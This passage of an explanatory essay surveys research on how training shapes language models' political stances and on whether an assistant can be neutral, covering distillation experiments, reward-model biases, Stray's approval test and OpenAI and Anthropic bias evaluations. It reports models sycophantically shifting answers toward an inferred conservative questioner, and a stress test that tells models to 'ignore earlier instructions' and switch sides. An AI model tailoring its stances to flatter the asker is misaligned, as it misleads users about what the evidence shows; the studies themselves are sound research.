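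They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways. One used supervised fine-tuning alone, and the other four followed it with DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO. GRPO has the model produce several answers to the same request and rewards those that score better than the rest.

If a trained model's answers match the first group's majority on $n_1$ questions and the second group's on $n_2$, its agreement score is

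$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Suppose a model matches the Democratic majority on 72 questions, the Republican majority on 18 and neither on 10. Its score is 72/90, or 0.8. If 70% of the answers in its training set were Democratic, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training set covered in different wording. Some amplification is expected if a model always picks its most probable answer, because a model that has learned to give the Democratic answer with a probability of 0.7 will then give it every time. But Liu and colleagues also found amplification when they used the full probabilities, so this can't be the whole explanation. Paths that ended with GRPO amplified least, and letting the model reason before answering reduced the effect. The effect persisted when they mixed in general task data and when they repeated the training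 with different random seeds.

The models' answers also shifted, though less, on survey questions that the training sets didn't cover. A developer who balanced the examples about abortion could therefore still change the model's stance on abortion through one-sided examples about taxes.

Balancing the last stage of training doesn't reliably correct an earlier lean either. Liu and colleagues created eleven versions of one model, ranging from one that agreed only with Republicans to one that agreed almost only with Democrats. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought all eleven close to an even score. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even score.

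Liu and colleagues trained on explicit opinions, which are only a small part of most helpfulness data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained on material a business might plausibly use. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer them in dry academic prose from a free-market, left-leaning or balanced point of view. The answers were factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. Training GPT-4.1 on the free-market answers moved it to the right on most of the other subjects tested, such as criminal justice, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

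Even training a model to favour country music had an effect. The researchers trained it on 100 conversational questions, such as a request for a song to play on a long drive, with answers that favoured country music. They then asked the original and trained models 85 questions designed to draw out hard-right views, and had GPT-4.1 rate how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09 and the trained model scored 0.65.

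Some of the change is apparently a greater readiness to say extreme things in general, rather than a move to the right or left. The model trained on free-market economics became more extreme on the hard-right questions, from 0.09 to 0.28, but also on a matching set of hard-left questions, from 0.11 to 0.31. The training sets were also small and deliberately one-sided, while a general assistant learns from many kinds of data at once. The shifts persisted when Graham and colleagues mixed in generic data, but their results apply most directly to companies that adapt a finished model to one narrow job.

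The direction of such a shift can be hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one model trained to favour teams from coastal American cities and another trained to favour southern teams. The researcher expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but the particular changes had no clear explanation.

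### Sums and facts

A cleaner test of non-interference would use training data with no opinions at all, not even about music. Liu and colleagues came close to this in a second experiment. As teachers, they used pairs of models they had trained to lean in opposite directions, for instance towards Democrats and towards Republicans. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a standard set on common-sense reading, academic knowledge or school mathematics. Smaller student models then learned from the teachers' answers.

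The student models picked up their teachers' leanings. The student of the more Democratic teacher ended up more Democratic than the student of the more Republican one whichever set of questions the researchers used, even when the questions were mathematics problems. The same pattern held for the pairs that differed on religion and education, for all three student models, and on survey questions that neither teacher had seen in training.

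The teachers had learned from thousands of explicit opinions, and the researchers picked ones with clear leanings. An ordinary teacher would presumably pass on less. But developers often train small models on the answers of a larger model, which always has some stances. This result is the strongest evidence against non-interference, because a developer who read every training example would find nothing to object to.

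In an earlier paper, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of model and four datasets of facts, which covered science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

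Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lean. The first was that the datasets contained political material, but the researchers found it in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements shared some feature of style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, they trained a very simple model that uses only runs of three words. It showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, which a language model had written, but not on the other three datasets.

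The lean also varied by topic. The reward models favoured the left on labour unions and renewable energy but the right on taxation, so they probably hadn't learned a general preference for the left. Some left-leaning statements, such as those on climate, may fit the scientific evidence better, but the researchers didn't try to separate this from bias.

The experiment is also limited as a test of non-interference because it measured the reward models' final lean, but not how far training on the facts had moved it. A pretrained model assigns no scores to statements until someone turns it into a reward model, so there was no earlier lean to compare with. No direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared, and later work suggests the lean has a different source.

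### The starting model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for that source in the models that developers build reward models from. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in the vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained two reward models on the same comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

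Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", more than those built on Gemma did, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, before any preference training.

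The researchers then trained their own reward models using the same data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Making the difference small took roughly 100,000 comparisons, about three times the number of requests that InstructGPT's annotators ranked. A third family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

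This fits the simplified formula for the score. If the comparisons carry little information about the weight $w$, the reward model tends to keep the weight it started with. Even if annotators based every choice on shared values, the reward model could therefore still differ depending on which company's pretrained model the developer used.

Single words are a narrow test, though, and preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is not a stance on any contested question. Christian and colleagues also trained only small reward models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, although the difference between the two families appeared in models with up to 70 billion. The study gives stronger evidence that values survive preference tuning than that those values determine what an assistant says about immigration.

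Pretraining probably matters for political stances as well. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in open training data with those of the resulting models on eight policy issues and found a correlation of 0.88. The pretraining data contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the post-training data. Eight issues are too few to show how much each stage contributes, and a correlation can't establish that the data caused the stances. But together with the experiments, this result suggests that pretraining and example answers usually do more than ordinary comparisons to set a model's stances.

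### Side effects of training for one value

Developers sometimes deliberately train an assistant to have a value such as honesty or empathy. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested what else this training changes. They pooled four standard preference datasets, had a language model label the values in each answer, and selected the pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value. For each of 15 values, they then used DPO to train eight open models to prefer the answer that expressed it.

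The training changed the models' behaviour but hardly affected their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Models trained for justice also talked more about fairness, and those trained for creativity talked more about innovation. All 15 versions expressed more empathy and validated users more. Models trained for honesty or empathy refused more harmful requests, while those trained for creativity refused fewer, fewer even than models trained for violence.

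Training doesn't account for all of these changes, because the researchers also instructed the trained models to express the value in question. For models that already followed instructions, the instruction accounted for most of the change. One of them, from the French company Mistral, expressed the chosen value in 2.8% of its answers with neither training nor the instruction, 4.5% with training alone, 42.9% with the instruction alone and 48.8% with both. The labels were also unreliable for some values. Human annotators confirmed the label in about 77% of cases overall, but in only 38% for empathy.

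Arora and colleagues isolated the effect of $\beta$, the setting that controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. They varied $\beta$ while keeping the instruction the same. Models trained for fairness expressed it in 39% of their answers with $\beta$ at 0.9 and in 82% with $\beta$ at 0.01. An engineer who lowered $\beta$ to improve some unrelated result could double how often the assistant brings up fairness.

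### What a stance score misses

The results of all these experiments depend on how the researchers measured stances or values, and a single score can hide differences that users would notice. *Value Drifts*, for example, gives the label "neutral" both to a model that refuses to discuss immigration and to one that carefully sets out both sides.

The agreement score that Liu and colleagues use has a different weakness. A model scores 0.5 if it gives the Democratic answer to half of the questions and the Republican answer to the other half. A model with that score could be firmly Democratic on guns and firmly Republican on abortion without being neutral about either.

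Two models with the same score may also differ in how easily someone can change their answers. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing party's answer. Among models that had two stages of training and ended up balanced in their ordinary answers, those that were already balanced after the first stage switched 58% of the time. Those that leaned towards one party after the first stage switched only 5% to 7% of the time.

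The form of the question also affects which stances a model expresses. Many studies have found that leading models lean left, often by making them agree or disagree with fixed statements. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, points out that this format rules out a balanced answer. When Tam instead gave a finished Llama model 84 unfinished sentences, on politics and other subjects, it responded to the political ones by describing several perspectives. Its internal activity still contained a pattern that separates Republican from Democratic text, and earlier work had shown that amplifying this pattern makes the model write partisan text. Training had changed what the model said by default but had not removed its ability to write partisan text.

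Models also adjust their answers to who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires, and all six leaned left. When the questioner appeared to be a conservative Republican, their answers moved to the right, and these shifts were about eight times as large as shifts to the left. One reading is that the models already assume an anonymous questioner is fairly left-leaning, so part of their usual left lean would be sycophancy towards the researcher they assume is asking.

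Results from open models may also differ from what users of a commercial assistant see. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that companies can add hidden instructions about political questions after training, block some requests, or alter answers before they reach the user.

### Unchanged from what?

A pretrained model hardly has stances, although non-interference assumes that a model has them before helpfulness training. Tam gave the pretrained version of Llama the words "Abortion access in America should be", and it continued with "a right, not a privilege". Given "Medicare for All would", it predicted a disaster for the American people. It continued each text in the voice of someone likely to have written it, so it sounded progressive in the first case and conservative in the second.

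Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question to get pretrained models to answer. A different cue might have produced a different starting point and so a different shift. Part of the 0.38 rise in neutrality may also reflect a model learning to answer as an assistant. Before this training, the model continued the text as some unknown author, so there was no assistant's stance on immigration to preserve.

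A developer could choose another starting point, such as the model after supervised fine-tuning, but that model already reflects the stances in WildChat, Alpaca or whatever else it was trained on. The developer could instead aim for an even score between two parties, or for the average opinion of some population, but would then have to defend the choice of parties or population. Comparing two trained models avoids having to choose a neutral point, because the difference between the WildChat and Alpaca models, or between the students of opposite teachers, doesn't depend on what one takes as neutral.

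### An effect is not a judgement

Suppose a developer trains a model only on correct solutions to sums written by a Republican-leaning teacher, and the model becomes more Republican. This case is a counterexample to non-interference but not to value-freedom. In Ward's terms, the training affects something people value, but the developer doesn't need to appeal to that value to justify preferring correct solutions.

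Conversely, annotators can take sides on an issue such as the walk to school without changing the model's political stances. A developer therefore can't use stable political scores to prove that its annotators took no sides.

But the distinction excuses a developer only while the effect is unforeseeable. Once the developer knows that a teacher model's political leanings can pass through its sums, it has to decide whether to use that teacher, find another or correct the result afterwards. It needs a reason for that decision, and the sums being correct doesn't provide one. The same applies to choosing between Llama and Gemma, or between WildChat and Alpaca. These choices also make containment harder, because a developer could publish every instruction it gave its annotators without disclosing any of these choices.

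## Whether an assistant can be neutral on disputed questions

A developer that can't keep every stance out of its training data can still try to make its assistant treat both sides of a dispute fairly. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise something like this, and the United States government requires it of language models that federal agencies buy. Whether anyone can keep such a promise depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers worked out several meanings while arguing about what a state owes to citizens who disagree.

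### Neutral in procedure, aim or effect

John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency. A government is neutral in aim if it does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's overall view of morality and the good life. It is neutral in effect if its actions make no such doctrine more or less popular. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible in practice, because even fair institutions draw people towards some ways of life and away from others. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition of neutral aims and extends it from governments to AI developers.

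Neutrality of effect would be a bad goal for an assistant even if a developer could achieve it. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) imagines a developer who measures how people intend to vote before and after they talk to a model, then adjusts the model until the conversations no longer change those intentions. Such a model might argue with users who were about to change their minds, hide facts from them or lie to them. Some people should change their minds because they have come across better evidence.

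A shift in people's opinions after they talk to a model is weak evidence that the model is biased. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people discuss politics with several models. People of all political leanings became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone, though they had told them to include their own "subjective thoughts". The shift may have been legitimate if the models won people over with good arguments, but not if they did so by leaving out important facts.

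No procedure for handling disputed questions can be free of all moral values. Anyone who judges whether a summary of the abortion dispute is fair needs some idea of what fairness requires, such as giving each side's best arguments. But a procedure that relies only on impartiality and consistency seems possible. For instance, a developer can tell annotators to apply the same rules whichever side a user is on.

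People can also aim to be neutral, although that aim is hard to check and does little to ensure a neutral result. An annotator who wants to be fair may still prefer a summary that says "fetus" because everyone she knows uses that word.

The political philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A summary that gives both sides equal space in plain words is more neutral than one that gives one side three-quarters of the space and calls the other side extreme. It is harder to compare a summary that divides the space equally but uses one side's vocabulary throughout with one that divides it 60 to 40 in words that both sides accept. To rank them, someone has to decide whether space or vocabulary matters more.

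### The case against full neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible in theory and, with current methods, in practice as well.

One reason Fisher and colleagues give is that neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. They are right, so an assistant cannot be neutral in the sense of taking no moral position at all. Someone who thinks abortion is murder may see a tolerant summary of the debate as complicity. But many people on both sides want to conduct the dispute peacefully and would accept tolerance as a reason for describing it fairly. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that neutrality is value-free than against the claim that opposing sides can agree on it. Fisher and colleagues partly concede this when they allow that some forms of neutrality, such as neutrality in how people justify political principles,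 may be possible for anyone who accepts values like tolerance.

They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are positions too. This is a good objection to an assistant that recommends compromises. If a user asks whether abortion should be legal and the assistant replies "up to twelve weeks", it has sided against everyone who prefers a different rule. The objection is weaker against an assistant that only describes the competing views, since it can describe them without taking a position.

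Refusing to discuss a disputed question favours whichever side is already stronger, so it isn't neutral in its effects. An assistant that refuses to discuss tenants' rights, for example, leaves a tenant worse off against a landlord who can afford a lawyer. The developer therefore has a reason to care about the effects of refusal, but those effects don't show that it meant to favour landlords.

Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can confirm that an action is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intentions. That seems to prove less than they want, since some jurors are impartial even though nobody can be certain that they are.

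Some argue that an assistant cannot be neutral, partly for technical reasons. Training data and annotators have leanings, and a language model chooses its words partly at random. Because of this randomness, even a model that is balanced on average will sometimes give a slanted answer. If two in every hundred answers about abortion lean one way and two lean the other, users as a group get balanced treatment, but four in every hundred get a slanted answer.

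Together, the arguments show that an assistant cannot be neutral in the sense of relying on no values or having no effects. It could still describe disputes by rules that both sides could accept, and mostly succeed in following them.

### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways developers can still approximate neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to everything one assistant does, and one to all the assistants on the market.

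| Level | Approximation | What someone asking about abortion would get | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | No answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side's questions is itself a bias |
| One answer | Avoidance | A related fact, such as last year's number of abortions | The reply may confuse the user, and a bare fact can sound like an endorsement |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Someone has to define "reasonable", answers get long, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
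| One answer | Output transparency | A one-sided answer with a label that admits it | The answer can still do harm despite the label |
| One assistant | Uniform neutrality | The same treatment as every other user | The assistant ignores what this user needs |
| One assistant | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own politics | Users hear less from the other side |
| One assistant | System transparency | A published account of the assistant's leanings | A known lean can still influence people's decisions |
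| All assistants | Neutrality through diversity | A choice between assistants that lean in different directions | Users get contradictory answers, and some of the assistants may be unsafe |

A developer can't adopt all eight approaches to neutrality, because uniform neutrality requires an assistant to ignore the user's politics and reflective neutrality requires it to copy them. One company also can't supply neutrality through diversity, and Fisher and colleagues note that most current models share a liberal leaning.

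One comparison of neutrality techniques rates each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, which is the user's freedom to get the information they choose. Uniform neutrality does well on everything except user agency, while each of the other techniques does well on only three of the five. Uniform neutrality is therefore the best choice if all five qualities matter equally, but someone who cares most about user agency would reject it.

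One proposal for system transparency is a "Political Nutrition Label" modelled on food labels. It might report a model's economic and social leanings separately and describe its training data and evaluators. The proposal does not settle who should decide what goes on the label. A government, a company and a group of users would probably choose different dimensions.

Their own experiment involved value choices from the start. They put several kinds of question to four models from 2024 and early 2025 and recorded which technique each model used. They had first chosen the response they wanted for each kind of question, and they describe these choices as subjective. On 48 statements based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, they wanted a direct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave one 65% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the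 question 17% of the time, both of which counted against it. Presenting several views would have counted in its favour on ordinary political questions, where they wanted that response. GPT-4o presented several views on 99% of these, while the Chinese model R1 took a side on 21%.

The United Nations' declaration prohibits torture, and most people would agree that an assistant needn't present a case for it. But the declaration also includes rights to paid holidays and free elementary education, and people dispute how far governments must provide these. Small differences between the models deserve little weight because GPT-4o sorted the answers, including its own, and a check by two people on a small sample found 75% agreement.

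### An answer that each side calls fair

Stray proposes letting the people in a dispute judge whether an answer is fair. A researcher surveys people on each side and asks whether the answer fairly represents their view, given that it may represent other views too. Stray calls a "yes" approval, even if the person would have written a different answer. The best answer has "maximum equal approval", which means the same share of each side approves and that share is as high as possible.

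Few real texts will get exactly equal approval. A workable version scores each text by the lowest approval it gets from any side and chooses the text with the highest score. If $a_s(y)$ is the share of side $s$ that approves of text $y$, the chosen text is

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\,\min_s\,a_s(y)$$

Suppose an assistant could give any of three summaries of the abortion dispute. Most of the lopsided summary covers the case for abortion rights. The two-camp summary sets out the main arguments for and against at length. The broad summary covers both camps more briefly and adds views in between, such as allowing abortion early in pregnancy but not later. The approval figures are invented.

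| Summary | Supporters of abortion rights | Opponents of abortion | Lowest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Two-camp | 62% | 58% | 58% |
| Broad | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two-camp summary is the best choice because at least 58% of each side calls it fair. Requiring exactly equal approval from both sides would mean choosing the broad summary, although both like it less. The lopsided summary would be chosen if the two sides' approval were averaged, with 65%.

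Ordinary preference tuning is likely to fail here. If seven of ten annotators support abortion rights, overall approval is 75% for the lopsided summary (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%) and about 61% for the two-camp summary. A reward model trained on these annotators' votes would tend to favour the lopsided summary. Stray's test would still choose the two-camp summary, because its result doesn't depend on how many people are on each side.

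Stray modelled the test on Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. Wikipedia's editors ask whether the main participants in a dispute could all agree that an article presents their views accurately and as fully as the context allows. Opponents in the abortion debate, for example, could agree on this without agreeing about abortion. Stray also thinks developers could train a model to predict each side's approval, much as a reward model predicts annotators' choices, so they wouldn't need a survey for every question.

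The test would need fairly large surveys. With 100 people on each side, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a researcher couldn't tell whether 62% and 58% really differ, or be confident that the two-camp summary beats the broad one.

### Which sides count, and what if one is wrong

Someone has to decide which groups count as sides before the survey can begin. Suppose the researcher also surveys people who would allow abortion early in pregnancy but not later. Of these, 45% approve of the lopsided summary, 35% of the two-camp summary, which mostly ignores them, and 48% of the broad one. The lowest approval from any group is then 40% for the lopsided summary, 35% for the two-camp summary and 48% for the broad one, so the broad summary wins even though nobody in the original survey has changed their mind.

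Stray would include positions that many people hold, or that have consequences for many people, and thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Software can help by finding clusters of opinion in data, but someone still has to set the cutoff for inclusion. Stray regards this as perhaps the hardest part of the proposal and a weak point, since an adversary could make a fringe position look popular. A company could ask the public where to set the cutoff, but it would have to decide which public to ask.

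A test that judges answers by their lowest approval from any side gives the most power to the side that is most easily offended. If opponents of abortion considered every summary that explained the case for abortion rights unfair, and no more than 20% of them ever approved of one, their approval would always be the lowest. The test would then choose between summaries by the opponents' ratings alone. This could happen, because people who care strongly about an issue tend to see even careful news reports as biased against them. Stray suggests that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

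A separate problem arises when one side is wrong about the facts. Some opponents of abortion believe that it causes breast cancer, but large studies have not supported this. If many of them gave low ratings to every summary that corrected the belief, a summary that omitted the evidence could score higher than an accurate one. Stray expects accurate answers to do well when people value accuracy, but people who value accuracy can still be mistaken about which summary is accurate.

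The wording of the survey question helps to some extent. A person who thinks the Earth is flat could agree that an answer describes the flat-earth view fairly, even if the answer then explains why the Earth is round. Stray would leave such views out of most answers, because constant hedging about well-supported facts is tiresome. He would include them when the user holds them or when a policy debate depends on them.

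A developer could go further and reject inaccurate texts before surveying anyone. This seems better than letting every side vote on the facts, and it resembles the minimum standard of accuracy and honesty that Kazeev and Phan defend. But someone then has to decide which facts are settled. That is easy for the shape of the Earth and fairly easy for breast cancer, but harder for a disputed economic forecast, where the amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of being wrong.

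Stray writes that AI systems "can't and shouldn't be value-free", and he bases the test on the value of equal respect for people who hold different opinions, whatever the merits of those opinions. That value is widely shared, but it may be a poor guide when the sides are very unequal in power. Stray accepts that fairness sometimes requires more than neutrality.

### OpenAI's deference to the user

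In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support people's ability to decide and act for themselves, and take care in their work. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company made the change because more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

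OpenAI promises deference more than neutrality. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company prefers a chain of command because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", so it openly bases its reluctance to make value judgements on a value judgement of its own.

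*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the new version with the old one, quotes a passage on the risk of paternalism when a model "privately decides" what someone really wants. The assistant may mention a consequence that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision. This puts what users intend ahead of what they would want if they were better informed, both of which are on Gabriel's list of things an assistant could follow.

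Mowshowitz also says that few people would disagree with any of the five values, but that the values often conflict. In the headache example, minimizing harm might favour answer B, which sends the user to a doctor, while faithfulness to a user who wants to avoid appointments favours answer A. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", so when a parent asks whether a nine-year-old may walk to school alone, somebody has to decide which town's norms are relevant.

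In an earlier version of its guidelines, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave detailed rules for disputed questions. Models were to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by giving relevant context and the strongest arguments for each position without taking a stance. The company admitted that this might be controversial, because an assistant could stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 version as a whole philosophically and practically similar to the one it replaced.

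Those rules made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. Models were to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Hardly anyone would object to these examples, but they don't establish which disputes the exception covers. Many opponents of abortion think it violates the right to life, and many supporters of abortion rights think a ban violates women's rights. Presenting both views therefore assumes that abortion falls outside the exception.

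The same rules required models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. Stray's test would often give a different result, because it weights small and large groups equally. Acceptance also varies by country, and a popular view can have little evidence behind it.

Some of OpenAI's value choices appeared only in its examples. In one, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved answer is a warm yes. OpenAI rejected an answer that also recommends reflecting on the nation's unfinished ideals, on the grounds that this implies there is a correct way to celebrate. Most users may well want the approved answer, since the question sounds like a request for reassurance, but some Americans would still regard that answer as taking a side.

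### How OpenAI measures political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the claim that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". To test this, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, two that lean slightly liberal or conservative, and two that lean strongly and use emotional language. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

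The grader checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing to engage without a good reason. All five concern how the model behaves rather than what users believe afterwards, so the evaluation measures something close to procedural neutrality. This seems the right choice, given Stray's objection to models that never change anyone's mind.

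GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. In practice, then, OpenAI treats neutrality as a matter of degree.

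OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased.

OpenAI's evaluation depends on several judgements that don't show in the score. OpenAI took the topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes, and began with American English, though it says early results suggest that the same faults appear elsewhere. The evaluation penalises uneven coverage only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, so someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI also had to write a neutral version of each question. The neutral question on family values is "Are young moms happy?", which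 some people would find an odd midpoint between a question about reproductive choice and one about media hostility to young mothers.

The evaluation still has some value. If one model amplifies users' anger and another doesn't, the scores should show it, and people in both parties have reason to care about that difference. The scores are much weaker evidence that the better-scoring model treats every dispute fairly, because the same company wrote the standard, the example answers and the grader's instructions.

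### Anthropic's matched requests

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, takes a similar position on political disputes. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. The constitution compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. The restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Claude should still state plain facts directly. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document.

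To measure even-handedness, Anthropic gives a model matched pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. A grader checks whether the model helped equally well with both. In results from November 2025 covering 1,350 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94% of the time and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic's even-handedness measure tests for uniform treatment, so a model could do well on it by writing equally fiery and one-sided essays for two opposing positions. Anthropic scores separately whether answers acknowledge opposing views. Uniform treatment may also be the wrong standard when one side's case depends on a factual mistake, since an honest essay for that side would have to be weaker.

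The definition of even-handedness also affects the scores. Anthropic repeated part of its evaluation on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If a user asks for an essay supporting one party and gets polite remarks about the topic, Claude's grading reasonably counts that as unequal treatment, but someone who thinks of neutrality as not taking sides could reasonably accept it. Part of the gap between the graders comes from this difference in definition, though their scores also aren't fully comparable for technical reasons.

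### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

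The word "intentionally" means that the standard mainly concerns what developers intend. If a model leans left because of its pretraining data, its developer has a defence that would not be available if the developer had written left-leaning instructions. The standard also allows judgements that users can see, which resembles the transparency that Fisher and colleagues propose.

The order sets no numerical test. It required the White House budget office to let vendors show compliance through documents such as a model's hidden instructions, specifications and evaluations. The office issued guidance for agencies' contracts in December 2025. A vendor could presumably submit an evaluation like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and the company's own definition of bias would then largely determine whether its model complied.

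The order's examples are less neutral than its general principle. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and associates it with a list of ideas, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. It names no comparable dogma from the right. Americans disagree about whether systemic racism exists and what the term means. A model that follows the order's general principle would describe that disagreement fairly, but a vendor that reads the list as a warning might train its model to dismiss one side.

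The order applies only to what the government buys. Fisher and colleagues point out that a wider rule could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. They still see a role for government in encouraging competition and transparency. A purchasing rule avoids some of that conflict, but a vendor that sells the same model to all its customers may well change it for everyone to comply.

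### Whether imperfect neutrality is worth seeking

Judges have political views, and appeals courts exist partly because judges make mistakes. People expect a judge to hear both sides, give reasons and withdraw from a case if she owns shares in one of the companies involved. These rules don't make her perfectly neutral, but litigants are much better off with them. Similarly, Wikipedia's editors often argue about which views are fringe, yet their neutrality policy still gives them a reason to remove a loaded adjective.

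Neutrality can therefore still be worth seeking even though it can't be fully achieved. Fisher and colleagues argue for as much of it as possible, because a neutral assistant leaves people free to make up their own minds and suits a world in which reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure who is right.

Partial improvement also seems practical. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as leaning left. They also found that a small change to the prompt makes many models give more neutral answers, which more users trust. Users may trust an answer because it omits something they dislike, so perceived neutrality isn't the same as fairness. But if a small change makes an assistant acceptable to more people who disagree with one another, a company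 needs a good reason not to make it.

A developer can still go wrong by pursuing one part of neutrality at the expense of the rest. Giving two views equal space makes an answer look more balanced, but it misleads users if the evidence for one view is poor. Refusing all political questions treats users equally but doesn't help them. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI regarded refusal to discuss a polarizing topic as an agenda in itself, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Fisher and colleagues count refusal as an approximation of neutrality. They seem to be right about fairness between users, while OpenAI seems to be right about the effect on a user who needed the information.

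A reputation for neutrality can also be harmful, because users who believe that an assistant has no bias may not allow for the bias it has, as readers can with a newspaper they know is conservative. A company that publishes its assistant's remaining biases along with its scores would reduce this danger, though Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence even people who know about the bias.

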